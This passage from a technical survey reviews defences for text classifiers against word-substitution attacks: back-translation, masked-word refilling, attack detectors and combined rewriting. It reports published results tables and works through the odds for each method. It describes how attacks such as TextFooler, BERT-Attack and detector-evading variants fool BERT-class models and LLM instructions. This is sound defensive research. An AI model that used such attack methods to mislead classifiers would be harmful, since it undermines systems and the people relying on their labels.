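These figures also suggest that voting over the three languages would add little. If each pivot restores the label with probability *p* = 0.49, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>, or 87%. The chance that at least two do, which a majority needs, is 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>, or 49%, the same as for one pivot. Voting helps when each pivot is right clearly more than half the time, and here each is right about half the time. In practice the pivots will often fail on the same texts, since Spanish and French share much of their vocabulary. That would lower the 87%, but it gives no reason to expect the vote to do much better.

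Finally, the measure counts a return to the earlier label as a success, whether or not that label was correct. In one worked example, a customer complains about a haircut, "an awful experience", which Bhandari and Chen list as positive. PWWS changed "awful" to "awesome", and the label became negative. Round-trip translation then changed the word to "amazing", and the label went back to positive. This counted as a successful defence, although the correct label for the complaint was negative.

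### Other measurements

Wang, Bao and colleagues obtained better results on SST-2, also with BERT. They prepared attacked texts in advance, ran a spelling corrector on them, and then rewrote them in one of four ways.

| Rewriting | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 36.2% | 11.8% |
| Random synonyms for a quarter of the words | 90.5% | 59.6% | 35.2% |
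| Random neutral adverbs inserted | 89.5% | 54.9% | 43.7% |
| One element replaced by a masked language model | 86.2% | 57.2% | 43.1% |
| Back-translation | 91.5% | 76.6% | 54.1% |

Back-translation restored the most accuracy against both attacks and reduced accuracy on clean text the least. It recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler and 52% of that lost to BERT-Attack. The comparison slightly favours back-translation, because the masked language model replaced only one element of each sentence while translation could change all of them. Training BERT on back-translated reviews as well raised clean accuracy under the defence to between 92% and 93%, but hardly changed the results on attacked texts. These results apply only to attacks prepared in advance. When the attack could query the defended classifier during its search, Wang, Bao and colleagues found almost no benefit from back-translation.

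Both studies found that text altered by TextFooler was easier to repair than text altered by an attack that takes its substitute words from a masked language model. This is probably because masked-model attacks change the meaning more often, as crowdworkers found in a study by Hauser and colleagues. An accurate translation system will carry the changed meaning into the pivot language and back.

The most recent measurement, in *TextShelter*, covers three small neural networks and BERT. The full defence first restores lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", then corrects spelling and finally back-translates. The paper also tests each step separately on 2,000 IMDB reviews that contain both character changes and word swaps. Back-translation raised accuracy the most. On SST-2, back-translation alone also outperformed DISP, the trained word-repair system. These results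 support the ranking that Wang, Bao and colleagues found, but they add little about current classifiers because the newest model tested is BERT.

Jiang and colleagues used a stronger translator, but their victim classifiers were again BERT and RoBERTa. Large language models used as classifiers lose less accuracy to these attacks, and it is still unknown how much of that lost accuracy round-trip translation would recover.

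### Languages other than English

Word-substitution attacks also work outside English, but there appear to be no measurements of back-translation as a defence there. *Expanding Scope* (2023) shows that attacks designed for English can fool Chinese classifiers once the attacker uses Chinese synonym resources and language models. It also introduces attacks specific to Chinese, including one that replaces a word with another that sounds the same. Back-translation may do badly against this attack. Unlike synonyms, which often share a translation, words that merely sound alike usually have different ones, so the pivot text may contain a translation of the wrong word.

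English is the obvious pivot for a text in another language, because translation systems have more training data for English than for any other language. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual test of detectors for machine-written text, pivots through English for all non-English texts and through Chinese for English ones, for translation quality. Even with English as the pivot, a text can lose a lot if its language has little translated text for systems to learn from.

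*destroR* (2025) includes back-translation among its attacks on Bangla text classifiers. The attacker regenerates whole sentences by translation and looks for versions that change the label. A defender who back-translates every incoming text applies the same operation, and so risks changing labels too. Before using back-translation in a new language, it is worth running a few hundred unattacked texts through the round trip and counting how many labels change.

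## Masking words and refilling them with a language model

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) introduced mask refilling as a defence against word substitutions. Li and Qiu had earlier helped to design BERT-Attack, one of the attacks the defence is meant to stop.

1. Make N copies of the text. Ten or eleven is typical.
2. In each copy, pick a share m of the words, usually at random, and replace each one with a mask, a marker for a hidden word. Typical masking rates are 20% and 30%. Some versions also insert extra masks between words, which lets the model add words.
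3. Have the masked language model predict a word for every mask.
4. Submit each refilled copy to the classifier.
5. Combine the N outputs, for example by averaging each label's score over the copies and choosing the label with the highest average.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats this method as the forerunner of text defences based on diffusion. DiffuseDef, the main successor it describes, adds and removes noise in the classifier's internal vectors without changing the words, so it is not a rewriting defence.

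### The odds of hiding the attacker's words

Random masking rarely hides all of the attacker's words. Suppose that a text has 40 words, that the attacker has changed 4 of them, and that the defender masks 30%, or 12 words. The chance that exactly *j* of the attacker's words are among the 12 is

C(4, *j*) × C(36, 12 − *j*) / C(40, 12),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

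| Attacker's words hidden | Chance |
|---|---|
| none | 22.4% |
| 1 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| all 4 | 0.5% |

Masking hides at least one of the attacker's four words in about 78% of copies, and an average of 1.2 per copy. Even with eleven copies, there is a 94% chance that none of them hides all four, so refilling mostly weakens an attack and seldom reverses it.

Whether that is enough depends on how far the attack has pushed the text past the decision boundary. Assume, optimistically, that refilling a masked adversarial word always neutralises it and that the other refills do no harm. If neutralising one word restores the correct label, 78% of the copies are classified correctly and a majority vote succeeds. If two words must be neutralised, only 35% are classified correctly and the vote fails.

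Real attacks often change more words than this. TextFooler replaces 22% of the words in AG News items, or about nine in a 43-word item. Masking 13 of the 43 words hides at least one of the nine in 97% of copies, but hides all nine in only about one copy in 800,000. Masking is more likely to miss every changed word in a short film-review sentence. If three of its 20 words are changed and six are masked, all three changed words remain in 32% of copies.

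Raising the masking rate improves these odds but leaves the model fewer words to work from. In the 40-word text, masking half the words hides all four of the attacker's words 5% of the time. Masking 90% hides all four 64% of the time but leaves only four words visible. Most masks also fall on words the attacker didn't change, nearly 11 of the 12 on average at a 30% rate.

There is good evidence that refilling a single word can be enough to change the classifier's label on an attacked text. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that masks one word at a time, fills the gap with each of the model's three best predictions and counts how often the label changes. On AG News items attacked with TextFooler, at least one of the three refills changed the label for about 54% of the words, although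 TextFooler replaces only about a fifth of them. On unattacked items the label rarely changed.

### Random or targeted positions

Random masking needs no knowledge of the classifier or the attack, but most of the words it masks are harmless. A defender who can guess which words cause the misclassification can mask fewer words.

*In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2022) presents LMAg, a method that makes this guess from the classifier's gradients. The gradient for a word measures how strongly a small change in that word's vector would move the classifier's top score. LMAg picks word *i* with a probability proportional to *w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0.6</sup>, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the size of that word's gradient. An exponent of 0 would make every word equally likely, and a very large one would always pick the same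 few. With 0.6, a word whose gradient is eight times as large as another's is about 3.5 times as likely to be picked.

Weighted masking is much more likely to hide the attacker's words. Suppose that the gradient for each of the attacker's four words in the 40-word text is eight times as large as the gradient for each other word. Masking eight words at random would hide 0.8 of the attacker's words on average, and weighted masking would hide just under two.

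Xu and colleagues kept some randomness in the choice of words to mask because the words that matter most to the classifier may also carry the meaning. If every adjective that expresses an opinion is masked, the language model can easily refill the review with the opposite opinion. LMAg also needs access to the classifier's internals, so it cannot protect a classifier that the defender can only query.

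The tests of LMAg used a 20% masking rate, ten copies and a majority vote, on BERT classifiers for five datasets and against five attacks. On texts attacked in advance, LMAg raised accuracy by an average of 51.5 percentage points. Adversarial training did about as well, at 53.7 points. When the attack could query the defended system during its search, the gain fell to 17.3 points for LMAg and 6.6 for adversarial training. The main comparison does not include uniform random masking, so it doesn't show how much the gradients contribute.

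The detector built by Zhang and colleagues gives indirect support for using gradients to choose which words to mask. When it masked only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, it detected attacks about as well as when it masked every word in turn. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) also chooses words by their gradients, but it gives the classifier the masked text instead of refilling the gaps.

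Defenders without access to gradients can look for words that don't fit. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023) measured the perplexity of attacked texts, or how unpredictable they are to a language model. PWWS attacks on BERT raised the average from 317 to 793 on SST-2 and from 93 to 185 on IMDB. Their defence masks only words missing from a standard vocabulary, which are mostly misspellings, and picks the refill closest in spelling. They point out that this step doesn't help against word substitutions, because the substitutes are normally real words, so they handle those separately, without masking.

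In *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023) present Mask-Defense, which masks each word in turn and ranks the words by the probability BERT assigns them. Starting with the least probable word, it goes through BERT's top 50 predictions and accepts the first one that is close enough in meaning to the current word. It stops after three replacements.

In one AG News item, about a football match between Ireland and Cyprus, TextFooler had changed the label from sports to world news.

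| Original | After TextFooler | After Mask-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| manager | governance | manager |
| win | getting | victory |
| had | ha | were |
| Kerr | Keir | Keir |
| Brian | Daren | Daren |
| so many | where countless | where countless |
| pulled | kicked | kicked |

Three replacements restored the label, although only "manager" is the original word and five of the attacker's eight substitutes are still there.

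Mask-Defense restored the correct label for 79% of the AG News items and 76% of the Yelp reviews that TextFooler had attacked successfully. For PWWS attacks, the figures were 69% and 66%. About 98% of correctly labelled clean texts stayed correct. These are strong results for so few changes, but all of the attacks were prepared in advance.

Mask-Defense's failures are consistent with the margin explanation. On AG News texts attacked with TextFooler, the classifier's average loss (the negative logarithm of the right label's probability) was 1.28 for texts that Mask-Defense repaired and 2.24 for those it didn't, corresponding to probabilities of about 28% and 11%. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the method works near the decision boundary but falls short on texts that the attack has pushed further from it.

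They suggest that TextFooler's texts were easier to repair than those of PWWS because TextFooler has stricter filters. Another likely reason is that Mask-Defense measures closeness in meaning with the same word embeddings that TextFooler uses to find its substitutes, so the original word is usually close enough to be accepted. The synonyms PWWS takes from WordNet may lie further apart in the embeddings.

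### What to put in the gaps

The simplest rule is to take the model's most probable word, as LMAg does. The copies still differ because their masks are in different places. Sampling from less probable words would add variety but lower quality somewhat. Zhang and colleagues' detector worked slightly better when it tried the three best predictions instead of only the best one. Trying more than three made detection worse, which they attribute to noise from improbable words.

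A word that fits the gap may still have the wrong meaning, such as "bad" where the masked word was "good". Mask-Defense includes a meaning check that is meant to prevent such reversals. The methods that mask at random have no such check and rely on the other copies to outvote a wrong refill.

Several gaps in one copy are harder to fill than a single gap. BERT normally predicts all the hidden words at once, so neighbouring refills may not fit together. One refilled review in the paper by Li, Song and Qiu begins "I am the the general sense notion". BERT also learned from texts with only 15% of the words hidden, while some defenders hide 30%. In most tests by Zhang and colleagues, masking one word at a time detected attacks better than masking many together. But a defender who wants to repair the text would usually miss the attacker's words with only one mask per copy.

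The choice of model matters less. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, improved the same detector's accuracy in nearly every test, usually by up to 3 points. Further training the model on the task's own texts added 1.4 points on average. This training needs no labels and teaches the model what a typical film review or news item looks like. These results are for detection, so they are only a rough guide to how much repair would benefit.

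### Results on film reviews and news

Li, Song and Qiu tested the defence on IMDB and AG News, using ten copies of each text with random masks and inserted masks. In their main experiments, one model both fills the masks and classifies the result. Its training loss is the sum of its errors in labelling the clean text, labelling a randomly masked copy and guessing the masked words. They also used a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors slightly in the most harmful direction and trains the model to label and reconstruct the text despite the shift.

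The table shows the results for BERT when the attack queries the defended system during its search. K is the length of the attack's candidate list. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that the defence recovered.

| Dataset | Attack | K | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 83% |
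| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% | 77% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 53% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% | 45% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% | 48% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3% | 49.7% | 27% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% | 21% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1% | 22.5% | 11% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on IMDB and 1.4 on AG News. The defence did much better on IMDB's long reviews, where the attacker changes a smaller share of the words.

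The results also depend heavily on K, the number of candidate substitutes for each word. An attacker with 50 candidates can find more harmful ones than an attacker with 12, but many of the extra candidates are poor synonyms. Li, Song and Qiu argue that long candidate lists seriously damage the meaning of the text. If so, some of the failures at K = 50 are texts whose original label is no longer correct. But TextFooler's usual setting is 50, so the results at K = 12 are for a weaker attack than most papers use.

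RoBERTa with the defence did slightly better than BERT on IMDB, reaching 84.2% against TextFooler at K = 12. Its gain on AG News is unknown because the undefended RoBERTa row for AG News repeats the IMDB row in all five columns, almost certainly a copying error.

### Which part of the method does the work

Li, Song and Qiu ran an ablation on 100 IMDB reviews with K = 12, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. They found that most of the gain comes from using several copies.

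| Set-up | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 10% | 5% |
| One copy, no inserted masks | 92% | 11% | 3% |
| One copy | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Several copies | 94% | 72% | 60% |
| Several copies, joint training | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| Several copies, adversarial training | 93% | 86% | 77% |

A single refilled copy hardly helps, probably in part because the attacker gets a new random rewrite with every query. Suppose that 5% of the rewrites of each version of the text happen to get the wrong label. An attacker who submits 100 versions then has a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, which ends the search. The 87% clean accuracy shows that single rewrites do go wrong quite often. Averaging several copies makes these chance errors much rarer.

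In a separate test, however, increasing the number of copies brought no further improvement. Li, Song and Qiu suggest that averaging over more copies gives the attacker a smoother score, which makes small differences between candidate words easier to see.

The test used only 100 reviews, so the rise from 72% to 76% with joint training could be chance. The rise to 86% is more convincing, but it is partly due to adversarial training, which also helps without refilling. In the main IMDB test with K = 50, the adversarial training method FreeLB++ alone reached 45.3% against TextFooler, compared with 51.0% for the full defence. The headline results therefore overstate what a defender would gain by adding mask refilling alone to an ordinary classifier.

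### Substitutes that survive and steer the refill

The refilled copies often still contain the attacker's words. In one example, the undefended BERT classifier mislabelled a positive IMDB review after a few mild word swaps. Against the defended system, TextFooler changed far more words, including "forever" to "endless" and "common" to "general", and still failed. Li, Song and Qiu print four refilled copies of this second version. "Endless" and "general" each appear in three of them, yet the classifier gave every copy a probability of between 76% and 81% of being positive.

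One copy reads "can not last for endless years". The model evidently kept "endless" and filled inserted gaps on either side of it with "for" and "years". When an attacker's word is not masked, it becomes part of the context from which the model predicts neighbouring words. At a masking rate of 30%, each of the attacker's words stays visible in 70% of the copies, so this must happen often. Here the refill only made an awkward substitute grammatical. If the attacker had replaced "good" with "bad" and "bad" stayed visible, the model would tend to choose neighbouring words that fit "bad", which could strengthen the attack.

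### Attacks that draw on the same kind of model

Mask refilling is particularly weak against BERT-Attack and BAE, because their substitutes also come from a masked language model. If the defender masks the attacker's word, BERT may well predict it again, or predict another of the attacker's candidates. The substitutes also fit their context, so a method that flags improbable words is less likely to find them.

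BERT-Attack (Li et al.) keeps its candidate words close in meaning to the original by leaving the original visible to the language model. A defender cannot do the same, because the visible word might be one the attacker substituted.

The weakness is clearest on AG News, where the defence recovered about half as large a share of the lost accuracy against BERT-Attack as against TextFooler, at both candidate list sizes. On IMDB the difference was much smaller. The defence still helps because the attacker searches the list for the most damaging word, while the defender takes a probable word without regard to the classifier's score.

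Refilling also cannot remove the extra words that BAE inserts, because it only replaces each masked word with another. In tests by Garg and Ramakrishnan, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 44% when BAE could only replace words to 19% when it could also insert a word beside each replacement.

They observed that, on that dataset, BAE's replacements harmed a BERT classifier less than TextFooler's did. They suggest that a classifier fine-tuned from BERT still represents words much as the original model does, so BERT's own suggestions disturb it less. If so, a defender who uses BERT to refill words the attacker left unchanged should also do relatively little harm to a BERT classifier.

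### Separate models for filling and classifying

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) keeps the basic procedure but uses separate models to fill the gaps and to classify. It uses a ready-made BERT classifier and a second BERT model tuned to fill gaps in the task's training texts. It masks 30% of the words in each of 11 copies of the input text. Neither model had adversarial training, so the results better isolate the effect of refilling.

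The fairest comparison with the earlier method uses averaged scores for both. Against TextFooler with K = 12, MaskPure's accuracy was 63.9% on AG News and 73.0% on IMDB, compared with 61.5% and 81.5% for Li, Song and Qiu's method. MaskPure's IMDB figure comes from only 100 reviews, so its margin of error is about nine points. MaskPure also faced a stronger attack on IMDB, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 20.4% in the earlier paper. The two methods therefore look about equally good with K = 12.

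With K = 50 on AG News, MaskPure did better, at 53.5% compared with 34.9%. Gietz and Kalita suggest that joint training holds the earlier method back because a single model has to learn two tasks that may compete. The IMDB ablation gives no sign of this, since joint training left accuracy the same or slightly higher. But it compared joint training with a standard BERT filler, not one tuned separately on the task's texts, so it doesn't settle the question. MaskPure's best published results are much higher, but they depend on voting rules under which the attacker sees less of the classifier's scores.

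### Larger language models

A large language model can fill in the masked words itself before it classifies the text. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, did this with Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They prompted it to complete several masked copies of the text fluently without changing the meaning, then to classify the completed copies. The attacks could query the defended system.

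| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | After DeepWordBug | After TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | No defence | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| SST-2 | Masks left in place | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2 | Masks refilled | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News | No defence | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News | Masks left in place | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News | Masks refilled | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

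Masking without refilling gave little or no protection, so the refilling accounts for nearly all of the gain. However, when more than 60% of the words are masked, Ji and colleagues delete the masks instead of refilling them, because the model then tends to write a sentence with a different meaning. Neither of the attacks they tested consists purely of word swaps, so their results don't show how well the method handles word swaps alone.

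Refilling can make matters worse when the attacked text is an instruction. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) attacked the task description given to Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 rather than the texts to be classified. In one example, TextFooler changed "evaluate the sentiment" to "estimating the emotion". The defence masked the words that most affected the instruction's perplexity, replaced them with a masked language model's suggestions and kept the versions with the lowest perplexity.

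Under TextFooler, the share of the original accuracy that was lost rose from 17.4% without the defence to 18.2% with it, and under DeepWordBug it rose from 7.7% to 11.0%. Prompting the language model to repair the instruction reduced the losses to 13.0% and 1.6%. The difference is probably because selecting for low perplexity favours common wording, whether or not it describes the same task. Losing a few words is more likely to obscure the meaning of a one-sentence instruction than to obscure whether a review is favourable.

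## Choosing which texts to rewrite and combining several rewrites

A defender can rewrite every incoming text or only those that look attacked. Rewriting everything stops more attacks, but it also rewords the harmless texts, which are usually the great majority. Rewriting selectively requires a detector, a second classifier that estimates whether someone has tampered with a text. Any attacked text that the detector misses goes to the victim classifier unchanged.

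A defender can also combine several kinds of rewriting. Back-translation and mask refilling tend to leave different words unchanged, so if one fails, the other may still restore the right label.

### A detector followed by three rewrites

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, put both ideas into one defence.

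1. A detector, itself a fine-tuned BERT model, gives the probability that the text has been altered by an attack.
2. If the probability is below 0.5, the victim classifier labels the text as it stands.
3. Otherwise the program draws three transformations at random from a set of six and applies each one separately, which gives three rewritten versions.
4. The classifier scores the three versions, and the label with the highest average score becomes the output.

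The six transformations are back-translation, mask refilling, replacing words with WordNet synonyms, inserting adverbs before verbs, changing verb tense, and contracting or expanding phrases such as "it's".

Averaging lets one clear repair outweigh two narrow failures. If the three versions of a favourable review score 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45 for "positive", the average of 0.60 gives the right label, whereas a majority vote would give the wrong one. The choice of rule also affects how much an attacker learns from each query.

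Wang and colleagues trained the detector in two stages. First, they edited each training text once in the manner of the attack, for example by swapping some words for synonyms, without checking whether the label changed, and trained the detector to tell the edited texts from the originals. Then they ran the actual attack and trained the detector on the resulting adversarial texts. They trained a separate detector for each dataset and attack, so each was tested on the kind of attack it had been trained on, but a real defender may not know which attack to expect.

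They also trained the victim classifier on transformed copies of its training texts, so that rewriting a harmless text by mistake would do less damage. This training takes about six times as much computation. Without the transformed copies, clean accuracy falls by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

### Results with the attack querying the defence

The table gives the results for BERT. The attacks could query the whole defended system during their search.

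| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with the defence | After TextFooler, without → with | After BERT-Attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.4% → 87.0% | 16.7% → 66.8% | 13.3% → 61.5% |
| SST-2 | 92.6% → 92.6% | 36.2% → 73.3% | 12.8% → 65.2% |
| IMDB | 92.4% → 92.5% | 12.4% → 90.3% | 11.8% → 85.9% |
| MNLI | 84.0% → 84.0% | 11.3% → 69.2% | 9.5% → 65.4% |

Against TextFooler, the defence recovered between 66% (SST-2) and 97% (IMDB) of the lost accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. In a separate paper, the same team had found that back-translation alone gave almost no protection on SST-2 once the attack could query the defended classifier. The full defence adds a detector, random choice among transformations, averaging and a retrained classifier, any of which could explain the difference.

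### How much the mixture contributes

The experiments don't show how much back-translation or mask refilling contributes, because Wang and colleagues did not test the six transformations separately. If the three transformations drawn are always different, there are 20 possible draws. Four include both back-translation and mask refilling, twelve include one of the two, and four include neither. One of those last four combines adverb insertion, tense change and contraction, which would leave most of the attacker's nouns and adjectives in place.

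Results from an earlier defence suggest that using several kinds of rewrite adds little. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduced ADFAR, which also starts with a detector but rewrites flagged texts in only one way. It replaces 30% of the words with synonyms, starting with rare words and favouring common replacements. After TextFooler attacks, accuracy with ADFAR was 66.0% on MR, 75.6% on SST-2, 89.2% on IMDB and 67.8% on MNLI, all within 2.3 points of the mixture. The comparison somewhat favours ADFAR because its classifier was also trained on attacked texts, which alone raised accuracy on MR from 16.9% to 34.6%. Still, ADFAR needs neither a translation system nor a separate model to fill masks.

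Dong and colleagues tested back-translation separately, applying it only to text flagged by a detector. The detector runs two different neural networks on the text and flags it if their labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart. The program then back-translates the flagged text through up to 25 languages, and through chains of two languages if it needs more versions. It discards versions that the detector still flags and stops when a statistical test favours one label clearly enough.

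On texts that TextFooler had attacked in advance, this restored the right label for 55 to 57% of film-review sentences, 71 to 76% of news items and 87 to 91% of IMDB reviews. Random synonym swaps did worse on every dataset, restoring 39 to 40% of the film-review sentences. These swaps were weaker than ADFAR's, though, because they changed at most four words and didn't favour common ones. The victim classifiers were small networks that predate BERT.

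The detector was the main weakness on the film-review sentences. It caught only 67 to 68% of the attacked ones, so missed detections apparently account for about three quarters of the failures.

### Rewriting everything or only flagged texts

When Wang and colleagues dropped the detector and transformed every text, accuracy under attack rose by another 5 to 7 points, but accuracy on clean texts fell by 1 to 3 points. Bao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with ADFAR's synonym swaps.

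| Dataset | Texts rewritten | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | All | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| MR | Flagged only | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| SST-2 | All | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| SST-2 | Flagged only | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Both teams kept the detector, arguing that a real service should not give up accuracy on ordinary texts to guard against attacks that may never come. The choice is less obvious for a spam filter under constant attack.

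### When attacks are rare

If attacks are rare, most of the texts that even a good detector flags are clean. On MR, the detector built by Wang and colleagues caught 80.2% of the texts TextFooler had altered and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. If a service received 10,000 texts and attackers had altered 1% of them, this detector would flag about 80 of the 100 altered texts and 376 of the 9,900 clean ones. The defence would then rewrite about 456 texts, 82% of them clean, and let about 20 altered texts through unchanged.

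The same calculation for TextFooler on all four datasets gives:

| Dataset | Attacked texts rewritten (of 100) | Clean texts rewritten (of 9,900) | Clean share of rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80 | 376 | 82% |
| SST-2 | 91 | 1,871 | 95% |
| IMDB | 84 | 257 | 75% |
| MNLI | 88 | 1,089 | 93% |

The detector still leaves most clean texts unchanged, about 96% of them on MR and 81% on SST-2. But on MR, most of the rewritten texts would be clean unless attackers had altered more than 4.5% of the traffic.

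This is a good reason to rewrite flagged texts instead of refusing them. A filter that refused them would reject 376 legitimate texts in the MR example. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit such a filter to disrupt a service. In their tests on news items, 81 to 85% of the clean texts that the detector flagged were labelled correctly after repair.

Published false-positive rates can hide the problem. Dong and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of flagged texts that are clean, and they measure it on a test set in which half the texts are attacked. For one of their networks, on film-review sentences attacked with TextFooler, this share was 39% and the detector caught 67% of the attacks. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 43% of all clean sentences. If only 1% of incoming sentences were attacked, more than 98% of the flagged ones would be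 clean.

### Attacks that look natural

Wang and colleagues also used their detector to test how many attacks depend on unnatural wording. They allowed an attack to succeed only if the detector gave the altered text a probability below 0.5. This reduced TextFooler's success rate against an undefended BERT classifier on MR from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9%. They conclude that most successful attacks produce unnatural text and that BERT is less fragile than earlier papers claimed.

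"Natural" here means only that the detector accepted the text. A detector trained on TextFooler's output may learn to recognise patterns specific to that program, such as rare synonyms, rather than wording a reader would find odd. But the result shows that a selective defence rewrites only texts that look edited and leaves attacked texts with smooth, ordinary wording unchanged.

The result also suggests that the accuracy of 66.8% on MR is too optimistic, because an attacker who deliberately avoids detection can probably do more damage than the standard TextFooler search. A success rate of 35.2% leaves an accuracy of 86.4% × (1 − 0.352), or 56.0%. On IMDB the gap is much larger, 55% compared with 90.3%. Texts that get past the detector go straight to the classifier, so the same attack should work about as well against the full defence, unless the retrained classifier resists it better.

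BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern on MR. Avoiding the detector would leave accuracy at 74%, but the ordinary search lowered the defended system's accuracy to 61.5%. The search presumably found texts that the detector flagged but that were still misclassified after rewriting.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Detectors can work on attacks that resemble the ones in their training data. Bao and colleagues trained ADFAR only on texts altered by TextFooler, but it also raised accuracy on MR from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS, which swaps in synonyms as TextFooler does.

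Yang and Li trained their detector on BAE, PWWS and TextFooler, and it wrongly flagged only about 2% of clean texts. It caught only 60 to 65% of texts attacked by CLARE, which was not in the training data. Yang and Li suggest adding CLARE's texts to the training data, but a defender can't do that until the attack is known.

RTD-Guard, a detector by Zhu and colleagues, avoids this problem because it needs no examples of attacks. It uses part of ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had swapped into ordinary text. RTD-Guard masks the words that look most out of place and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then changes sharply, which takes two queries to the classifier. It could serve as the first stage of a rewriting defence, but that combination appears to be untested.

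An attacker can also target the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes changes to a text that mislead the detector while the classifier still gives the right label. These changes lowered the average accuracy of three detectors by 36 to 61 points. A defence that rewrites only flagged texts would rewrite some needlessly because of such false alarms.

### Repairing single words

A more precise approach is to find the altered words and replace only those. DISP, the trained word-repair system mentioned earlier, does this with two BERT models (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019, *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*). The first marks each word as altered or unaltered. For each word marked as altered, the second uses the two words on either side to predict a vector for the original word. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest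 to the predicted one.

Finding the altered words is harder than replacing them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced words in SST-2 texts with others used in similar ways, DISP found 55% of the altered words, and only 48% of the words it marked had really been altered. On IMDB, both figures were about 20%. DISP raised accuracy on the attacked SST-2 texts from 65.6% to 77.8%. Replacing the marked words with the true originals raised it only to 79.2%, so better replacements would have gained little. Most of the remaining loss came from altered words that DISP had missed.

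False alarms on single words also add up over a sentence. Bao and colleagues treated a text as attacked if DISP marked any word in it. On an equal mix of attacked and clean MR sentences, this caught 92% of the attacks, but 32% of the alarms were false, which implies that DISP marked at least one word in 43% of clean sentences. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of just under 3% per word would produce that result in 20-word sentences. ADFAR classifies the whole sentence at once, and its figures imply that it flagged only about 9% of clean sentences.

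In the tests by Wang and colleagues, where TextFooler could query the defence, DISP reached only 42.1% accuracy on MR under attack and lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 82.0%. Targeted repair still risks damaging clean inputs to current language models. A similar defence against spelling-type changes, described in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), restored 67% of the corrupted words, but its detector had a false-repair rate of 22 to 25%.

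### Using disagreement between rewrites to detect attacks

*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that rewrites every text first, then uses the results to decide whether the text has been attacked. The program corrupts about a quarter of the words, replacing half of them with synonyms and most of the others with masks, "unknown word" markers or random words. A BERT model trained to undo such changes then produces two restored versions. If the classifier gives them different labels, the system rejects the text. Otherwise, it uses the scores from the version the classifier labels with more confidence.

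TextFooler could query the defended BERT classifier in these tests. RMLM raised accuracy under attack from 1.8% to 54.7% on IMDB, from 39.0% to 81.0% on AG News and from 21.8% to 52.6% on SST-2. Accuracy on clean texts fell by 0.3 points on IMDB and AG News and by 3.1 on SST-2. The disagreement check, which refuses texts instead of repairing them, contributed 3 to 8 points of the gain against TextFooler and 13 to 21 against BERT-Attack, whose substitutes are harder to remove by refilling.

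Ambiguous clean texts can also produce two different labels. To limit false alarms, RMLM normally applies the check only when the classifier's confidence is high for both versions. With this condition, the check caught 5.9% of attacked texts on SST-2 and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean ones. Without it, the check caught 29.8% and wrongly flagged 11.9%. The condition probably exempts many attacks because attacked texts tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low.

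Wang, Liu and colleagues also designed an attack on the rewriting step. It extends PWWS by inserting special markers, including the mask. BERT tends to replace these with words that change the context. With the confidence condition switched off, the attack lowered accuracy on IMDB from 50.4% under ordinary PWWS to 33.4%, and on SST-2 from 44.1% to 18.7%. It needed about 40% more queries and changed far more of the text, so a reader would be more likely to notice it.

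## Trained rewriters and prompted language models as alternatives

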